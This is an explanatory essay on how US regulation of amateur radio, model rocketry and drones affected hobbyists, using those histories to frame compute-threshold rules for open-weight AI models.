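# How hobbyist technology communities came under restrictive regulation, and what it means for open-weight AI

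## How do safety laws come to bind hobbyists?

Governments regulate amateur radio, model rocketry, home chemistry, model aircraft flying and amateur biology mainly to protect people who take no part in them. A home-built transmitter can drown out a ship's distress call, a rocket motor is a tube of fast-burning propellant, and a drone can hit an airliner. For more than a century legislatures and agencies have passed rules against such dangers, often with companies, criminals or foreign states in mind, and those rules have also bound hobbyists. In the 2020s lawmakers began to write safety rules for artificial intelligence, where volunteers and small groups work with models that larger developers publish for anyone to download.

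A hobbyist is a person who practises a technology for interest or learning, without pay and outside an employer or licensed institution. The term covers a radio amateur but not a broadcaster's engineer, even if they own the same equipment. Hobbyists overlap with a wider group, people who create or modify products for their own use, whom Torrance and von Hippel (2015) call citizen innovators. *The Right to Innovate* cites surveys that put this group at 5.2% of American adults and 6.1% of British ones. The average American among them spent about $1,725 a year on these projects, counting time as well as money. On a budget of that size, a compliance cost that a company could easily afford can end a private project.

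A crackdown is a new ban, licensing requirement or enforcement campaign that makes a previously tolerated activity illegal or impractical. A carve-out is any provision that exempts hobbyists from a duty others have, or reserves something for them.

### Five ways a rule reaches a hobbyist

An outright ban applies to anyone who does the forbidden act, including hobbyists. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law against copying software and music, made it a crime to bypass the digital locks on those products. Tinkerers who want to understand or improve a device they own often have to bypass the same locks. Torrance and von Hippel found little evidence in the legislative history that the drafters knew this.

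A licensing law allows an activity only for people whom an agency has approved. In *Commerce in Explosives* (2006), the US explosives agency, ATF, required anyone buying a rocket motor with more than 62.5 grams of propellant to have a federal permit. The permit involved an application, a background check and possibly an inspection.

Registration rules apply to the equipment a hobbyist uses. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration, which controls American airspace, requires a registration number on any hobby aircraft heavier than 250 grams.

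A product-safety standard requires an item to have certain properties before anyone may sell it or use it in public. Torrance and von Hippel imagine a rule requiring a crash test for every modified car. A manufacturer would treat the test as an ordinary business expense, since it can spread the cost over all the cars it sells. Someone who has modified one car in a garage would have to destroy a car to get permission to drive.

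A supply rule applies to the seller of a material, part or service, and hobbyists may learn of it only when a part goes out of stock. On December 22, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before its sale in the United States, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of security risks. According to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, the components include motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, and new models on the list cannot get the approval they need for import or sale. The FCC said that people could keep using drones they had already bought, and shops could keep selling models it had already approved. But the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the American model flyers' association, warned in its *FCC Foreign UAS & UAS Component Decision* (2025) that virtually all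 model components come from abroad. Manufacturers can apply for conditional approval if they disclose their ownership and supply chain and commit to a plan for production in the United States. A person building one aircraft from imported parts seems unlikely to be able to use that procedure.

### Four kinds of carve-out, and how each can fail

A statutory exemption is the most formal protection, but the legislature that wrote it can also repeal it. Congress exempted model aircraft from new aviation rules in 2012 and repealed the exemption in 2018.

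An agency can also narrow an exemption without changing its wording. ATF's regulations exempted "propellant actuated devices", a class that includes nail guns. In April 1994 the agency wrote in a letter that a fully assembled rocket motor was such a device. Two hobby associations sued ATF in February 2000 over its regulation of rocket motors. That December, the agency wrote in a second letter that rocket motors were not such devices. In 2004 a federal court held the second letter invalid because ATF had changed its reading without first inviting public comment. ATF then took comments and adopted the narrower reading in its 2006 rule. The lawsuit had delayed this change and made ATF take comments first, but did not prevent it. Small motors stayed exempt on other grounds.

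The other ground for exemption was a threshold, a measurable line below which a rule does not apply. Motors with 62.5 grams of propellant or less needed no permit. A threshold depends on the equipment rather than the person, so it protects hobbyists only while their equipment stays under it, and whoever sets the threshold can lower it. In AI, several laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Since June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a threshold of 10^25, a tenth as high, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

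Reserved space is a share of a public resource that the state sets aside for amateurs. An American law of 1912 confined radio amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres and below, and they later gained bands of their own. Hobbies that need public airspace or the radio spectrum depend on the state in a way that home chemistry does not, because the government controls access and can give the space to someone else.

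Under recognised self-regulation, the law relies on a hobby association's safety code, tests or certification. The National Association of Rocketry, founded in 1957, tests and certifies rocket motors and writes safety codes. It has told ATF that manufacturers and public safety officials across the country accept these codes. This arrangement costs the state little and gives the association a reason to police its members. It lasts as long as officials trust the association, and each agency decides for itself whether to do so. ATF, for example, kept its permit rule for larger motors regardless of whether the association had certified them as safe.

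Hobbyists can keep any of these protections and still lose their suppliers, so a flyer who is allowed to fly may be unable to replace a motor. AMA (2026) reported that in August 2026 the FCC sought comment on a proposal that could also stop the import and marketing of certain foreign drones and parts, which the December order had left on sale.

### Why regulators measure a proxy

ATF worried that somebody would turn a rocket into a weapon. A shop assistant cannot measure that danger, but anyone can read the propellant weight on a packet. Weight is a proxy, a quantity that regulators can measure and that they expect to rise and fall with the danger.

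Proxies also save regulators work. ATF counted more than 1.5 million buyers of small rocket motors in 2004, when about 8,000 people and firms held explosives permits. The agency argued that without the 62.5-gram threshold, permit applications would have overwhelmed it and drawn staff away from work on more serious risks, including firearms licensing. The exemption therefore served ATF at least as much as the hobby, so lobbying may not be the reason it exists.

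A rule based on a proxy catches some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones. Rocket hobbyists who commented on ATF's proposal pointed out that a person could keep a thousand motors of 62.5 grams each, more than 60 kilograms of propellant, without a permit, but would need one for a single motor of 62.6 grams. ATF replied that rockets below the line have a shorter range and do less damage, and it cited tests whose results were largely classified. That is a reasonable defence of a limit on each rocket, but it doesn't address the commenters' example, which was about the total amount of propellant a person could store.

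Regulators can also use a proxy for the person. A 2026 discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would apply its duties only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank FPF. Revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, but it separates companies from hobbyists fairly well.

### Open weights and training compute

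An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes example data. An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Users who have the weights don't need the developer's computers to run the model, and the developer has no practical way to take back every copy.

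Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. With the same amount of text, a model that uses all its parameters on every token would reach 10^25 operations with about 110 billion parameters, and 10^26 with about 1.1 trillion. The formula covers the main training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training adds to the total.

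Training a model that takes 10^26 operations is not feasible at home. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, one chip would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26. Most hobbyists who work with a large model have downloaded one that a company trained, so a duty on the company can affect them as a supply rule does.

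Lawmakers chose compute for much the same reasons ATF chose grams. Heim and Koessler note that it is cheap to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. It also tracks cost, which keeps the burden off people with little money. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise attributes compute's popularity in law mainly to how easily, if imperfectly, it identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance.

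A fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models, because better training methods get more ability out of the same amount of computation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Heim and Koessler had also described the opposite error, in which a threshold covers models that used a lot of compute but may pose little danger. As chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold also begins to cover developers with modest means. Lowering the threshold to cover efficient companies makes this second error more likely.

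Changing the proxy does not remove the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this argument. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on a capability index, while its o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149. A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

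### Rules about capability

A capability-based rule applies because of what a technology can do, regardless of who holds it or what they intend. It tracks the danger more closely than a proxy does, so Heim and Koessler want capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. They would still use compute as the initial filter, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR.

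Hobbyists usually escape rules that set a threshold in grams or operations, because their equipment is small. A capability-based rule covers anything that can do what the rule describes, even if it is small and the hobbyist is unpaid and well-meaning.

In practice officials often turn a judgement about capability back into numerical limits. In June 2026 the FCC took toy drones off the Covered List because the Pentagon had judged that they lacked the "range, endurance, sensing payload, connectivity" (quoted by Notebookcheck) and data collection of ordinary consumer drones. To qualify as a toy, a drone must weigh no more than 150 grams, fly for no more than ten minutes and go no faster than 10 metres a second. It must have no camera or satellite navigation, and the FCC notice also excludes brushless motors, an efficient type of electric motor. According to AMA's *FCC Covered List Updates*,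 almost all AMA members' models fail at least one of these tests.

### What might explain the outcomes

When an exception follows lobbying, the timing is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, though hobby associations tend to credit their own advocacy. The toy-drone exception is an example. AMA had asked for relief for recreational flyers before the December order and pressed the FCC and Congress again after it, but the exception granted six months later was for toys.

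The central question about all these hobbies is whether the outcomes were caused by enthusiasts' advocacy or by accidents, wars, newcomers and industry interests. An accident or a war can make officials act within weeks on a risk they had tolerated for years. Newcomers can swell a hobby and change its habits faster than its associations can train them. A manufacturer that sells to hobbyists has reason to defend them, but Torrance and von Hippel warn that large firms may lobby for more regulation to keep competitors out. The evidence that advocacy caused an outcome is strongest where a draft rule changed after hobbyists objected, officials gave the hobbyists' reasons for the change, and no richer ally wanted the same thing.

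## How did radio amateurs lose most wavelengths and win a protected place?

A 1912 federal licensing law barred most radio amateurs from wavelengths longer than 200 metres, which ships, navies and telegraph companies wanted. By 1927 American amateurs had several bands of their own, and they still have parts of most of them. They lobbied throughout those years, but so did companies with more money. A treaty and a world war also changed what officials would allow.

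### The unlicensed years

Before December 1912 anyone in the United States could build a transmitter and use it on any wavelength. Most amateurs had spark sets, which produced bursts of radio waves by making a spark jump across a gap. Each burst spread over many wavelengths, so one station could easily drown out another in the same city.

The Navy complained of amateur interference from at least 1906, when amateurs disturbed its station at Newport, Rhode Island. White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* collects many such press reports. In 1907 the authorities found no legal way to stop an amateur who deliberately jammed the Washington Navy Yard. When the Boston naval station complained of interference, one reply was "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway?" Other amateurs relayed the Navy's messages when its stations broke down. Chicago had about 800 amateur stations by 1910, and their operators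 had agreed not to interfere with commercial traffic.

The Navy's equipment was primitive, and naval and commercial operators also interfered with each other. In 1910 Representative Roberts of Massachusetts showed a House subcommittee many cases of this. He wanted a board of seven, with no seat for amateurs, to draft rules for everyone. Three members would have come from government departments and three from companies, with one independent scientist, according to *Achievement of Federal Regulation*, a chapter in a retired Navy captain's history of naval radio (Howeth, 1963).

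Hugo Gernsback, who published the magazine *Modern Electrics* and owned a company that sold radio parts to amateurs, led the loudest campaign against the Roberts plan. In *Wireless and the Amateur* (Gernsback, 1913) he said he had fought the plan single-handedly and had caused some 8,000 amateurs to write or telegraph to Congress. Roberts told the hearing that the plan was not meant to put amateurs out of business. The committee approved it, but it never became law. Howeth lists two wireless companies and the makers of amateur equipment among the plan's chief opponents, and adds that Congress had little wish to antagonise business. The amateurs' letters may have helped defeat the plan, but they were not the only pressure on Congress.

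### What the 1912 Act did

Two years later Congress could no longer put the matter off. The United States had signed an international radio treaty in Berlin in 1906, but the Senate had not ratified it. In late 1911 the other members withdrew the American invitation to the next conference, in London. The Senate ratified the treaty in April 1912, and the government then needed a law to carry it out.

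President Taft signed the Radio Act on August 13, 1912. Regulation 15 of the Act covered private stations that neither did commercial business nor developed equipment for sale, though it never used the word "amateur" (U.S. Congress, 1912). These stations could not use a wavelength above 200 metres or more than one kilowatt of power. Within five nautical miles of a naval or military station, the power limit was half a kilowatt.

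Wavelength and frequency are two ways of describing the same wave. Radio waves travel at about 300 million metres a second, so:

frequency = 300,000,000 ÷ 200 = 1,500,000 cycles a second, or 1.5 megahertz (MHz)

Shorter waves have higher frequencies, so in modern terms the Act barred amateurs from frequencies below 1.5 MHz and let them use everything above that, which is nearly all of today's radio spectrum.

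In 1912 hardly anyone wanted that part of the spectrum. Ships used waves of about 300 to 600 metres, and stations that needed to reach further used longer ones. Experience supported this choice, because shorter waves fade faster as they travel along the ground. Engineers did not yet know that short waves could travel great distances through the upper atmosphere.

By the 1920s many amateurs believed that officials had chosen 200 metres to kill the hobby. In one version of the story, an official said, "Put 'em down below 200 meters, and they'll soon die out". White finds this somewhat melodramatic, since Gernsback and other friends of the amateurs had supported the limit.

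The text of the Act is also hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy the hobby. The Secretary of Commerce and Labor could allow a particular station longer waves or more power, and could waive the regulations entirely where no interference was possible. The Act fined the owners of stations whose signals spread over too many wavelengths, but it fined amateurs only after a written warning and a chance to adjust their transmitters.

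### Did Gernsback cause the amendment?

Representative Alexander introduced a radio bill on December 11, 1911, that made no provision for amateurs. In a February 1912 editorial, Gernsback (1912) proposed limiting amateurs to one kilowatt and to wavelengths either up to 200 metres or above 1,000 metres. An amended bill in April limited them to one kilowatt and 200 metres. A year later, Gernsback wrote that Congress had accepted the recommendation "in full" and that *Modern Electrics* deserved all the credit.

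The Act's numbers do match those in Gernsback's editorial, which may well have been their source. But Congress left out his request for the waves above 1,000 metres. That request was never realistic, because the government wanted the space for itself, and the Act kept private stations off most waves between 600 and 1,600 metres.

The government's own draft is a bigger problem for the claim. Howeth reports that federal departments wrote a substitute bill, S. 5334, which let amateurs use frequencies above 1 MHz, or wavelengths below 300 metres. Congress then raised the minimum frequency to 1.5 MHz, which lowered the maximum wavelength to 200 metres. Howeth does not date the draft, so it could have come before or after the editorial. Either way, officials had been prepared to let amateurs use longer waves than Gernsback proposed for this part of the spectrum. If the editorial influenced Congress's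 change, it contributed to amateurs losing the waves between 200 and 300 metres.

Gernsback was not the amateurs' only spokesman. Charles Stewart of the Wireless Association of Pennsylvania represented an amateur group at the Senate hearing, where he asked for minor changes and promised to support necessary controls. In the February editorial, Gernsback had told readers that the original Alexander bill would not hurt them "in the least", because it covered only communication between states. This assurance is hard to reconcile with the later story of a rescue.

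### Did amateurs delay news of the Titanic?

The *Titanic* sank on April 15, 1912, while Congress was considering the bill. In an encyclopedia article for Middle Tennessee State University, Sharon Morrison writes that amateurs on the East Coast filled the air with noise and kept the ship's distress signal from being relayed promptly. She cites no record of this.

Howeth's account supports a narrower claim, that amateurs may have slowed the news of the disaster. It gives no good evidence that they delayed the rescue. Several ships heard the distress call directly, including the *Carpathia*, which picked up the survivors. The nearest ship, the *Californian*, missed it because its only radio operator had gone off duty. Interference became a problem over the following 24 hours, when "chattering operators" made it hard for the *Carpathia* and the shore stations to stay in contact. Howeth does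 not say whether these operators were amateurs or professionals.

A Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the bill before the ship sank, so the sinking did not create the law either. Howeth thinks the disaster ensured that the bill would pass, which seems right, since the Senate passed it on May 7.

### How many amateurs were there?

Estimates of the number of amateurs differ so widely that the Act can appear to have wiped out the hobby. Gernsback congratulated 400,000 American amateurs on the new law, but the government issued only 1,185 amateur licences in the first four months of 1913. The total was still under 2,000 at the end of the year and passed 5,000 by the middle of 1914. Make:'s *Unleash The Amateurs*, a magazine history of the period, puts that last figure at roughly half the stations thought to exist.

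These figures count different things. Licences covered transmitters. Listeners needed no licence, but people of the time called them amateurs too. The Act also exempted stations from licensing if their signals stayed within one state and did not interfere with messages from outside it. Other operators ignored the law, which the government had little money to enforce.

The best estimate for 1914 is therefore about 10,000 amateur transmitters, half of them licensed. In 1910 there were several thousand powerful stations and many more small ones, so there is no sign of a collapse in numbers. Gernsback's figure of 400,000 is much harder to believe, even as a count of listeners, because *Modern Electrics* had a circulation of only about 52,000 in 1911.

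### The war and the Navy's bill

The Act required every licence to say that the President could close the station in time of war. In April 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, the government closed all amateur stations.

The Navy also needed radio operators, so it turned to Hiram Percy Maxim, an inventor who had founded the American Radio Relay League in 1914. The League organised amateurs into chains that passed messages from one short-range station to the next. According to Make: magazine, the Navy asked Maxim to find 500 operators in less than two weeks and had them within ten days. Perhaps 4,000 amateurs served in the war.

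The Navy still tried to take over radio. In late 1918 Representative Alexander, whose earlier bill had led to the 1912 Act, introduced a bill that would have given the Navy control of the country's radio stations. Maxim testified against it, and the League asked amateurs to write to Congress. In January 1919 the House committee set the bill aside.

The League later treated this as one of its great victories, and it was certainly better organised than the amateurs of 1912 had been. But the American Marconi company, whose business the bill threatened, also opposed the bill, as did members of Congress who disliked the idea of a government monopoly in peacetime. The bill would probably have been in trouble even without the amateurs' opposition.

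Amateurs then had to wait for the wartime restrictions to end. According to White's *Amateur Radio After World War One (1919-1925)*, they could listen again from April 15, 1919 and transmit from October 1. Four days later a Navy station in New York began a nightly broadcast for amateurs, partly to train them in receiving code. The Navy had failed to get its monopoly and now wanted amateurs as a reserve of operators.

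### Short waves turn out to be valuable

After the war amateurs replaced their spark sets with vacuum-tube transmitters, which put their power into a much narrower range of wavelengths. Tubes also made receivers far more sensitive. Ralph Mathews, a Chicago amateur, increased his station's range from 4 miles to nearly 3,000 over nine years. He did this before amateurs had moved far below 200 metres, so better equipment accounts for part of the improvement.

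In December 1921 the League sent Paul Godley, an experienced American amateur, to Scotland with a receiver. He heard more than two dozen American amateur stations, the first proof that their signals could cross the Atlantic. Two-way contact followed in November 1923, when Léon Deloy in Nice exchanged messages with Fred Schnell and John Reinartz in Connecticut on waves of about 110 metres. The two Americans needed special permission, because the Commerce Department had that year given ordinary amateurs a band from 150 to 200 metres and kept everything shorter in reserve.

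Short waves can travel far beyond the horizon because the ionosphere, a set of electrically charged layers of the atmosphere starting about 100 kilometres up, bends them back towards the ground. The lowest part of the ionosphere absorbs some of each wave, but it absorbs less at shorter wavelengths. A signal at 100 metres can therefore arrive stronger than one at 200 metres, although waves that are too short escape into space. Physicists suggested such a layer in 1902 but only confirmed it in the mid-1920s, after amateurs had used it.

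Rear Admiral Stanford Hooper, who ran much of the Navy's radio work, recalled in *History of Naval Radio* (Hooper, 1952) that in 1922 the Navy thought the amateurs' results "too freakish" for naval use. He began to study them seriously anyway because the ranges were so long and the power and cost so low. By then there were about 17,000 licensed amateurs. Their discovery had made their wavelengths valuable to other people, who were now likely to ask for them.

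### From permission to reserved bands

In July 1924 the Commerce Department gave amateurs additional bands near 80, 40, 20 and 5 metres, but they had to give up all access above 200 metres, which some special licence holders had kept until then. The longer waves went to broadcasting. According to White, the department had "temporarily" banned amateurs from broadcasting entertainment in January 1922 and never lifted the ban.

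Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, supported the amateurs. At a national radio conference that October, he told the committee dividing up the wavelengths to take care of the amateurs. Some companies disliked this but did not openly resist. The League now had a part in the process because Maxim sat on the committee, and it could cite the amateurs' recent achievements, but Hoover's support may have mattered more than either.

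A change in radio legislation from the same year is better evidence for the League's influence. A new House bill did not mention amateurs and gave the Secretary wide discretion over every kind of station. The League objected that a less friendly successor to Hoover could remove amateurs from the air. A month later, an amended Senate bill limited that discretion and named amateur radio in several places. Broadcasters had also wanted less discretion, but they had no reason to ask for a mention of amateurs. The Senate bill did not become law.

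Congress replaced the 1912 Act in February 1927, after the Commerce Department's legal authority had proved too weak to control broadcasting. White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)* describes the result, from the summer of 1926, as "near-chaos". The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission that could "classify radio stations" and decide what service each class should provide, according to the text on the website United States Early Radio History. The Act mentions amateurs in its rules on the secrecy of messages and does not set aside wavelengths for them, but the commission kept the amateur bands.

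Later that year, delegates at a conference in Washington wrote amateur bands into an international treaty. The treaty gave amateurs international recognition and a much firmer claim to their bands, but it also made those bands much narrower. The 40-metre band shrank from 1 MHz wide to 0.3 MHz, and the 20-metre band from 2 MHz to 0.4 MHz.

### The present bargain

The FCC, which took over from the radio commission in 1934, now governs amateurs through Part 97 of its rules. Part 97 opens with reasons for having an amateur service, including emergency communication, technical progress and a reserve of trained operators. Amateurs had offered the government these same services in the 1910s and 1920s.

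To transmit, an amateur must pass a written examination. There are three classes of licence, and each higher class requires another test and opens more of the amateur bands. The basic test has 35 questions on the rules, radio theory and safety, and the pass mark is 26. The FCC dropped its last Morse code test in 2007. An application for a new or renewed licence has cost $35 since 2022 and will soon cost $45, as ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026) reports. (ARRL is the League's modern name.)

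In return, amateurs can build or modify a transmitter without the FCC approval that equipment for sale normally needs, and they can use up to 1,500 watts on many bands. The examination partly replaces the product standards used elsewhere, because it tests the operator instead of the equipment.

Part 97 also limits what amateurs may do with this freedom. With narrow exceptions, such as for teachers, they may not transmit for pay or on behalf of an employer. This keeps businesses from using the amateur bands as a cheap substitute for commercial ones. Amateurs also may not encode a message to hide its meaning, except for a few purposes such as controlling a satellite. Anyone with a receiver can therefore check whether a conversation breaks the rules, but amateurs cannot send private information securely, even when helping in an emergency.

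Amateurs do much of the administration themselves. The Communications Amendments Act of 1982 let the FCC use volunteers to give examinations and watch for violations. Three qualified amateurs now supervise each test session. Under a 2019 agreement, the League also trains volunteer monitors, who listen to the bands and report serious cases to the FCC. This is recognised self-regulation, although the FCC still issues the licences and decides on penalties.

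The arrangement suits amateur radio because an amateur who jams a band mostly hurts other amateurs, who then have good reason to report it. The United States has more than 700,000 licensed amateurs, and the FCC's own staff could hardly examine and monitor them all.

### What happened on Citizens Band

In 1958 the FCC took a band near 27 MHz away from amateurs and opened it to the general public as Citizens Band radio, or CB, for short personal and business messages. CB users needed a licence but, unlike amateurs, did not have to pass an examination. The rules required them to identify themselves by call sign and keep conversations short, and barred them from using the radio just to chat.

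Few people followed these rules once CB became a craze. After the 1973 oil crisis, truck drivers used CB to find fuel and warn each other about speed traps, and millions of motorists bought sets. Many never applied for a licence. They used nicknames instead of call signs, and some added illegal amplifiers. Licence applications were also a problem for the FCC, which received about a million in January 1977 alone.

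The FCC ended individual CB licences in 1983, using a power that Congress had granted in the same 1982 law that allowed volunteer examiners. This shifted the controls from the user to the equipment. Anyone may now use CB without applying, as long as the radio is an approved model, and ordinary voice transmissions are limited to four watts. Mass disobedience helped to end individual licensing, though the volume of legal applications makes it hard to say how much. It did not win CB users the amateurs' freedom to experiment.

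Some of this disobedience led to restrictions on licensed amateurs. In 1978 the FCC banned the sale of amplifiers that covered frequencies around 27 MHz, because CB users were buying them. The ban also covered amplifiers for a neighbouring amateur band, where their use was legal. It stayed in force until 2006.

### A band in dispute

Amateurs can still lose frequencies to companies. Since 2024 the navigation company NextNav has been asking the FCC to reorganise the band from 902 to 928 MHz, where it wants to build a ground-based backup for GPS and a 5G mobile network. Amateurs may use this band only as secondary users, who must tolerate interference from users with a stronger claim.

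ARRL (2024) filed a formal opposition that September, and ARRL (2025) reported a further filing the following May. Communications Daily's *Amateur Radio Operators Concerned About NextNav PNT Proposal* (2025) quotes ARRL's argument that amateurs "would be displaced". ARRL also pointed to the many unlicensed devices that share the band, which gave it allies outside the hobby.

Those allies have far more money at stake. In July 2026 a committee of state utility regulators opposed the plan because it could force suppliers to change more than 160 million electricity, gas and water meters, at a possible cost of $100 billion. *NARUC Telecom Committee Opposes NextNav's 900 MHz Plan, FCC Pole Preemption Authority* (Athey, 2026) also reports that the House Appropriations Committee had put a provision to block the plan into a funding bill. *Dozens of Groups Urge Top Trump Officials to Oppose NextNav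 Plan* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in October more than 100 companies and trade associations asked senior officials to oppose the plan because they feared that a forthcoming FCC proposal on GPS backups might adopt parts of it.

In November one opponent, the International Association of Fire Chiefs, dropped its objection and urged the FCC to continue testing the technology, as Keith (2026) reports in *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue Review*. The FCC had not decided by the end of that month. If it rejects the plan, the utilities' $100 billion will probably have influenced the decision more than the amateurs' objections.

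## How did rocket hobbyists win their exemptions?

American rocket hobbyists accepted controls on their motors, whereas radio amateurs kept their wavelengths by accepting operator tests. In the 1960s the model rocketry association gave up home-made motors, and fire officials then wrote a national code under which even children could fly small rockets with factory-made ones. Adults who flew larger rockets won an exemption from federal explosives permits only in 2009, after a nine-year lawsuit.

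### Home-made rockets after Sputnik

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, teenagers across the United States began building rockets in garages and school laboratories. Hardly any shops sold ready-made motors, so most of the teenagers mixed their own propellant. Time's *The Young Rocketeers* reported that two Texas boys went to hospital with minor injuries after their copper-tube rocket failed to fly and then exploded when they went back to look at it.

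Making the motor is the dangerous part of the hobby. Burning propellant fills the motor with hot gas, which escapes through a nozzle and pushes the rocket forward. If the pressure is too low, the rocket stays on the ground, and if it is too high, the casing bursts. According to Time magazine, a crack in the propellant or a nozzle a few thousandths of an inch too narrow could cause an explosion.

Some groups managed these risks well, though most teenagers probably didn't live near one. Popular Mechanics' *These Rocketeers Play Safe* (1958) described a society in southern California that had tested or flown more than 300 rockets in 15 years without an accident. Its members launched from behind trenches and used a siren and a loudspeaker to warn people.

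### Where "one in seven" came from

By the mid-1960s, the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) estimated that home-made rockets had once killed or maimed one in seven people who tried to make them. Time's *Birds in the Hand* repeated the estimate in a report on the association's eighth national meet. The figure seems to have come from the American Rocket Society, a professional body, which had counted serious injuries.

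Time had reported the society's numbers a few years earlier. Among some 10,000 amateurs, 162 had suffered serious injuries in a sample period of six weeks. Over a year, that gives:

162 × 52 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,400 injuries

1,400 ÷ 10,000 = 14%, or about one in seven

The figure of 10,000 amateurs looks like a guess. If there were 30,000, the annual risk of serious injury would have been about one in 21. The calculation also assumes that the six weeks were typical. The society wanted officials to use "all practical means" to stop amateurs from making rockets or propellant, so it had little reason to prefer a cautious estimate. Even so, 162 serious injuries in six weeks is a lot for a hobby of either size. The later version, which turned injuries into deaths and maimings, has much less support, and it suited an association that was promoting a safer kind of rocketry.

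### Factory-made motors

G. Harry Stine was a rocket engineer who wrote for hobby magazines. In 1957 he and Orville Carlisle, a hobbyist who had designed small rockets, opened Model Missiles, Inc. The Museum of Flight calls it the first manufacturer of model rockets and their motors. Vern Estes developed a machine to mass-produce the motors and later ran the largest company in the business. Stine also founded the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) in 1957, originally called the Model Missile Association, and led it until the late 1960s.

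The association's first safety code allowed members to make their own motors. Stine (1958) printed the code's 15 rules in *Be Smart! Be Safe!* and explained each one. Members had to read about propellants before making a motor, work under the supervision of an adult such as a science teacher, and ignite the motor electrically from a distance. The code banned liquid propellants, explosive warheads and several families of chemicals.

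By the mid-1960s the code called for factory-made motors and recommended bodies of wood and paper. The association's director told Time that if a motor exploded, "you get nothing but confetti". A later *Safety Code* also limited a rocket to 453 grams (16 ounces) and its propellant to 113 grams (4 ounces).

This change moved the most dangerous step from the garage to a factory, where a manufacturer could make every motor the same way and test samples. It also gave fire marshals a label to check on each motor.

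The rule was good for business too. By the time of the eighth national meet, five companies made model rockets, and Estes Industries alone had sales of about $1.3 million a year. Stine had been both the hobby's chief advocate and a founder of its first manufacturer, so the hobbyists' influence in these years can't be separated from the industry's. But his company was already in business when he published a code that allowed home-made motors, which suggests he did not start out trying to make everyone buy manufactured ones.

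The exemptions left out people who wanted to make their own motors. NAR still calls this activity "amateur rocketry" and, in its *Safety Information*, distinguishes it from the "sport rocketry" it promotes. Some officials adopted the same distinction. New Jersey's explosives rules, for example, have separate parts for model rocketry and amateur rocketry.

Some people were still injured by factory-made motors. *Model rocket engine burn injuries*, by Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, found reports of 18 burns between 1975 and 1992 in a federal injury database. The paper called for stricter regulation, partly because federal rules set no minimum age for buyers. The database covers only a sample of hospitals, so the national total was higher. Injuries were still probably far less frequent than in the late 1950s, even though many more children were flying rockets.

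### California grounds the hobby

A safer motor did not make the hobby legal, because most fireworks and explosives laws did not distinguish model rockets from fireworks. Stine (1963), in *Rocket Trails*, described how treatment varied from town to town. Some officials ignored model rockets, some required a permit, and others banned them outright or discovered after years of sales that an old law already did. Very few places had a law that expressly allowed the hobby.

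California's fireworks law covered any object that "ascends into the air with a discharge of matter". The state fire marshal applied the law to model rockets, stopped shipments of motors into the state and confiscated those he could find. According to Stine, a manufacturer would have to spend more than $1,500 a year on licences. Each flyer would need an operator's licence, $25,000 of insurance or bond, and a launch site with a concrete bunker at least 50 yards from the launcher. A permit for each rocket cost $5. A few years later, the cheapest motors sold for 25 cents.

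These were rules for public firework displays, and few hobbyists could have met them. Stine wrote that a boy in Los Angeles had died trying to make his own motor, "maybe because he couldn't buy" a factory-made one. Stine gave no evidence for this explanation, but a ban on factory motors did remove the safer choice.

### The fire code

In 1962 NAR's lawyer, Richard Shaffer, drafted a model state law permitting the hobby under safety rules. The association gave it to adult members to take to their state governments because, as Stine put it, nobody listened to teenagers.

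Hobbyists had more success through the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body whose model codes many states turn into law. Around the mid-1960s, a NAR representative presented the association's safety work at an NFPA meeting. Delegates from a western state were planning a resolution to condemn model rocketry, but the meeting instead approved talks between NAR and the NFPA's pyrotechnics committee, and the NFPA invited Stine to join the committee. Two years later, the NFPA convention passed a tentative code without dissent, and a final version was due for a vote in May 1968.

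This account comes from NAR's own newsletter, *Model Rocketeer*, in American Aircraft Modeler (1968), which credits the association with preventing the resolution "without a doubt". Nobody can check what the delegates would otherwise have done. Later events are better evidence of influence, since the organisation that had nearly condemned the hobby let the hobby's chief advocate help write the rules. Manufacturers also helped revise them.

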